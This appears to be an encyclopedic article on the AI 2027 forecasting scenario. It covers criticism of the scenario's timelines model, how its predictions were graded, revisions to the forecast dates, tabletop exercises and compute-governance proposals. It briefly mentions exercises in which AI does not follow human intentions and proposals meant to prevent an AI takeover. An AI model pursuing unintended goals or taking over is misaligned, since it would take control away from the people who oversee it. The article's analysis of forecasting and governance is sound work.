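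The title made the dates easy to misread. Lifland explains in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026) that the schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Alexander wrote at the launch that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by publication, and that the other authors' medians fell later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had about an 80 percent chance of moving more slowly. The team added a note about this to the scenario's front page in November 2025.

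The organization counted about a million visitors to the website. In May 2025, Kokotajlo discussed the scenario with New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Later that month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat in an interview that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. Vance did not name Kokotajlo or AI 2027, but his description fits them and supports Mowshowitz's statement that the Vice President read the paper.

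Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. His answer shows that he had thought about the problem, but not that the scenario changed a decision. A story about a close race with China could even make some officials more determined to win it, which is not what the authors wanted.

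### The dispute over the original model

The dates in AI 2027 rested partly on a measure called the time horizon. METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, times skilled people on coding tasks and then finds how long a task can be before AI systems stop completing it reliably. The AI Futures Project team estimated the time horizon that a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers and works far faster, would have, and projected when AI would reach that horizon.

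In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of this model. In one of the model's main versions, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. Titotal objected that such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of what AI can do today.

Some arithmetic shows why. If the first doubling takes five months, an endless series of doublings takes only 50 months:

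5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50

Ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. So if a superhuman coder needed a time horizon a thousand times longer than the team assumed, which means ten extra doublings, the predicted date would be only about 11 months later. At a steady five months per doubling, it would be 50 months later.

The team kept the accelerating curve. *AI Futures Model*, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must eventually go to infinity. This is a reasonable argument that the trend will bend upwards at some point, but it does not show that the bend has begun or how sharp it will be. Kokotajlo found that replacing the accelerating curve with a steady exponential one, and changing nothing else, delayed his date for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034.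 If he also assumed that the faster growth of recent years would continue, the date was 2030.

The team conceded more on two other points. Titotal had noticed that a graph the team circulated showed a curve the model did not produce. When a LessWrong user wrote in *tdko's Shortform* about the slow pace of progress, one of the scenario's authors apologized for the graph, explained that it simplified the model, and agreed that it was fair to judge the team on it. Titotal also disputed how the model estimated AI's contribution to research in the years before a superhuman coder. The team later found a bug in that calculation.

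### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model starts from the same METR data but includes more factors that could speed up or slow down research. It runs many simulations with different assumptions. In each one, AI first takes over coding and then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from the results. The model estimates how quickly AI can improve itself once it surpasses the best human researchers at both.

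With Lifland's median assumptions and an accelerating curve, the old model had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one put it in December 2031. The team breaks down the five-year difference:

| Change in the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| New estimates, mainly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
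| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Part of the first change corrected a serious mistake. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so a lasting doubling of research effort does not double the pace of progress forever. In the old model it did, which the team says it had not realized.

An intelligence explosion is also less certain under the new model. In the median case, if only research taste improves after AI takes over the research, each doubling of research speed takes 20 percent longer than the last, so progress needs more computing power to keep accelerating. In 38 percent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last even without more computing power.

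The forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgment. Under Lifland's assumptions, the first model gave December 2028 as the date for a superhuman coder, but he distrusted the model and used 2030 as his own median. This was sensible given the errors later found, but it means outsiders cannot fully reproduce the forecasts from the published equations.

### How the 2025 predictions turned out

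*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that progress on its numerical measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the events the scenario described were on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
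| Date of a $500 billion company valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of METR's time horizon | The scenario's central path | 1.04 times that pace |

The programming test prediction missed by more than it seems to, because the best score was already 72 percent when the forecasters made it. They expected a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. The time horizon result also depends on the comparison, since growth was only 0.66 times as fast as predicted when measured against the faulty graph instead of the model's central path.

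The authors graded their own predictions, but they published a spreadsheet of all the numerical ones and combined them in one of the less flattering ways. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75 percent, and taking the median would have given 84 percent.

A critic at the blog Second Thoughts made a stronger objection. The story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the team itself estimated that this speed-up had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. The critic thought the 65 percent figure mainly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. One of the scenario's authors replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since exceeded the prediction. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it does not directly show that AI is accelerating research.

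The team raised its overall estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026 and to a range of 70 to 90 percent in August. Its biggest miss was on public attention to AI, which had grown much less than predicted, according to the survey it used. It also saw no sign of the merger of China's AI projects that the scenario places in mid-2026.

### Changes in the forecast dates

News coverage often mixed up the forecasts because the team used several milestones and its members disagreed. Since December 2025, the main milestone for coding has been the Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is more advanced, since it would make the human researchers unnecessary too.

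| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, intelligence explosion | 2030, superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Late 2029, Automated Coder | 2032, Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028, Automated Coder | Mid-2030, Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | End of 2028, Superhuman AI Researcher | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | 2027, Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027, Superhuman AI Researcher |

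The first change, to later dates, attracted headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. In January 2026, the team published a correction of common misunderstandings. According to a summary on the Longterm Wiki, the correction showed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own estimates had moved gradually. The model's result had moved much further than either man's estimate.

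In April 2026, both men moved their forecasts to earlier dates, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years of human work to one. At the faster doubling rate, that cut alone would bring the date forward by about six months. His forecast therefore depended heavily on his judgment of what the milestone required, which he could not check against any benchmark.

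In August, the team added two methods that avoid this problem, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo assumed that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had picked the inputs for each, and the team acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit their existing views.

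### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks on the investigation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), and used internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests. METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Taking 80 percent of the extra 0.9 gives the team's figure for how much AI alone had sped up progress:

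1 + (0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.7

When the team used its model to reproduce AI 2027, progress reached that speed around April 2027. On this measure, real-world progress had moved from behind the scenario to about five months ahead of it.

The team had not expected such a large speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given it less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. The team offers several possible explanations for the underestimate but has not settled on one.

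Its methods for the new forecast give dates more than a year apart. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, while extending Anthropic employees' reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure. That date is the least trustworthy, since it relies on the extreme runs of a model that had just been badly wrong.

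The evidence is also hard to check. The test scores behind METR's 1.9 estimate are public, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard the tests are assumed to be. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for AI's share of the acceleration, so the 1.7 figure depends heavily on METR's judgment of documents that outsiders cannot read.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the team moved in the right direction but went too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far under 50 percent. He also thinks that many people who changed their forecasts after the METR report should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration.

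### Tabletop exercises

The organization's tabletop exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The AI Futures Project says it has run more than 30. Participants have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

Each game begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way earlier but will consider extreme measures afterward. Most games end with superintelligence. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few turn into a world war. The AI follows human intentions in only some of the games.

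The team says the exercises helped its thinking and that many participants found them useful. The guest list shows that the team can get influential people to spend half a day on the problem, but nobody has published a study of whether they acted differently afterwards. The exercises' outcomes are poor evidence of what is likely to happen, since the designers chose the starting point and the players know they are in a game.

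### Policy proposals

The AI Futures Project released its second major scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, on July 9, 2026, after about a year of work. *AI 2027* was an attempt to predict events, but the announcement of *AI 2040* presents the new scenario as a recommendation. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls this the least bad plan it knows of and thinks it is plausible enough to aim for.

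On a podcast listed in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*, Kokotajlo responded to criticism of the plan and explained why he had already changed his estimate of the chance that policymakers would adopt it. His appearance shows that policy specialists are discussing the plan, but that is still far from either government accepting it.

A month later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four options that the United States could pursue alone. The authors generally suggest trying them in order of difficulty. The simplest is a temporary ban on making the most advanced models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. The authors call the proposals tentative.

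On September 30, Kokotajlo testified before the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census, according to the AI Futures Project. The invitation is good evidence that lawmakers wanted to hear from him. Showing that he influenced them would take more specific evidence, such as a senator changing position or a bill adopting one of his proposals.

In November, with its dates much earlier than those in Plan A, the team turned to measures that AI companies could start immediately. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any agreement to slow down needs such checks, because without them a company could break the rules on computers the auditors do not know about. He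 wants to slow research as well as the training of new models. If researchers kept finding better methods during a pause in training, companies could make a sudden leap when it ended, and China could steal the methods in the meantime.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published eight days later, added a limit on the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals. In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used to improve AI from 64 percent to 19 percent, and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 percent to 51 percent. Sorting the jobs would be difficult because some safety research also makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean would count such research towards the limit, which would make cheating harder but could discourage useful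 safety work.

They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting, such as Plan A.
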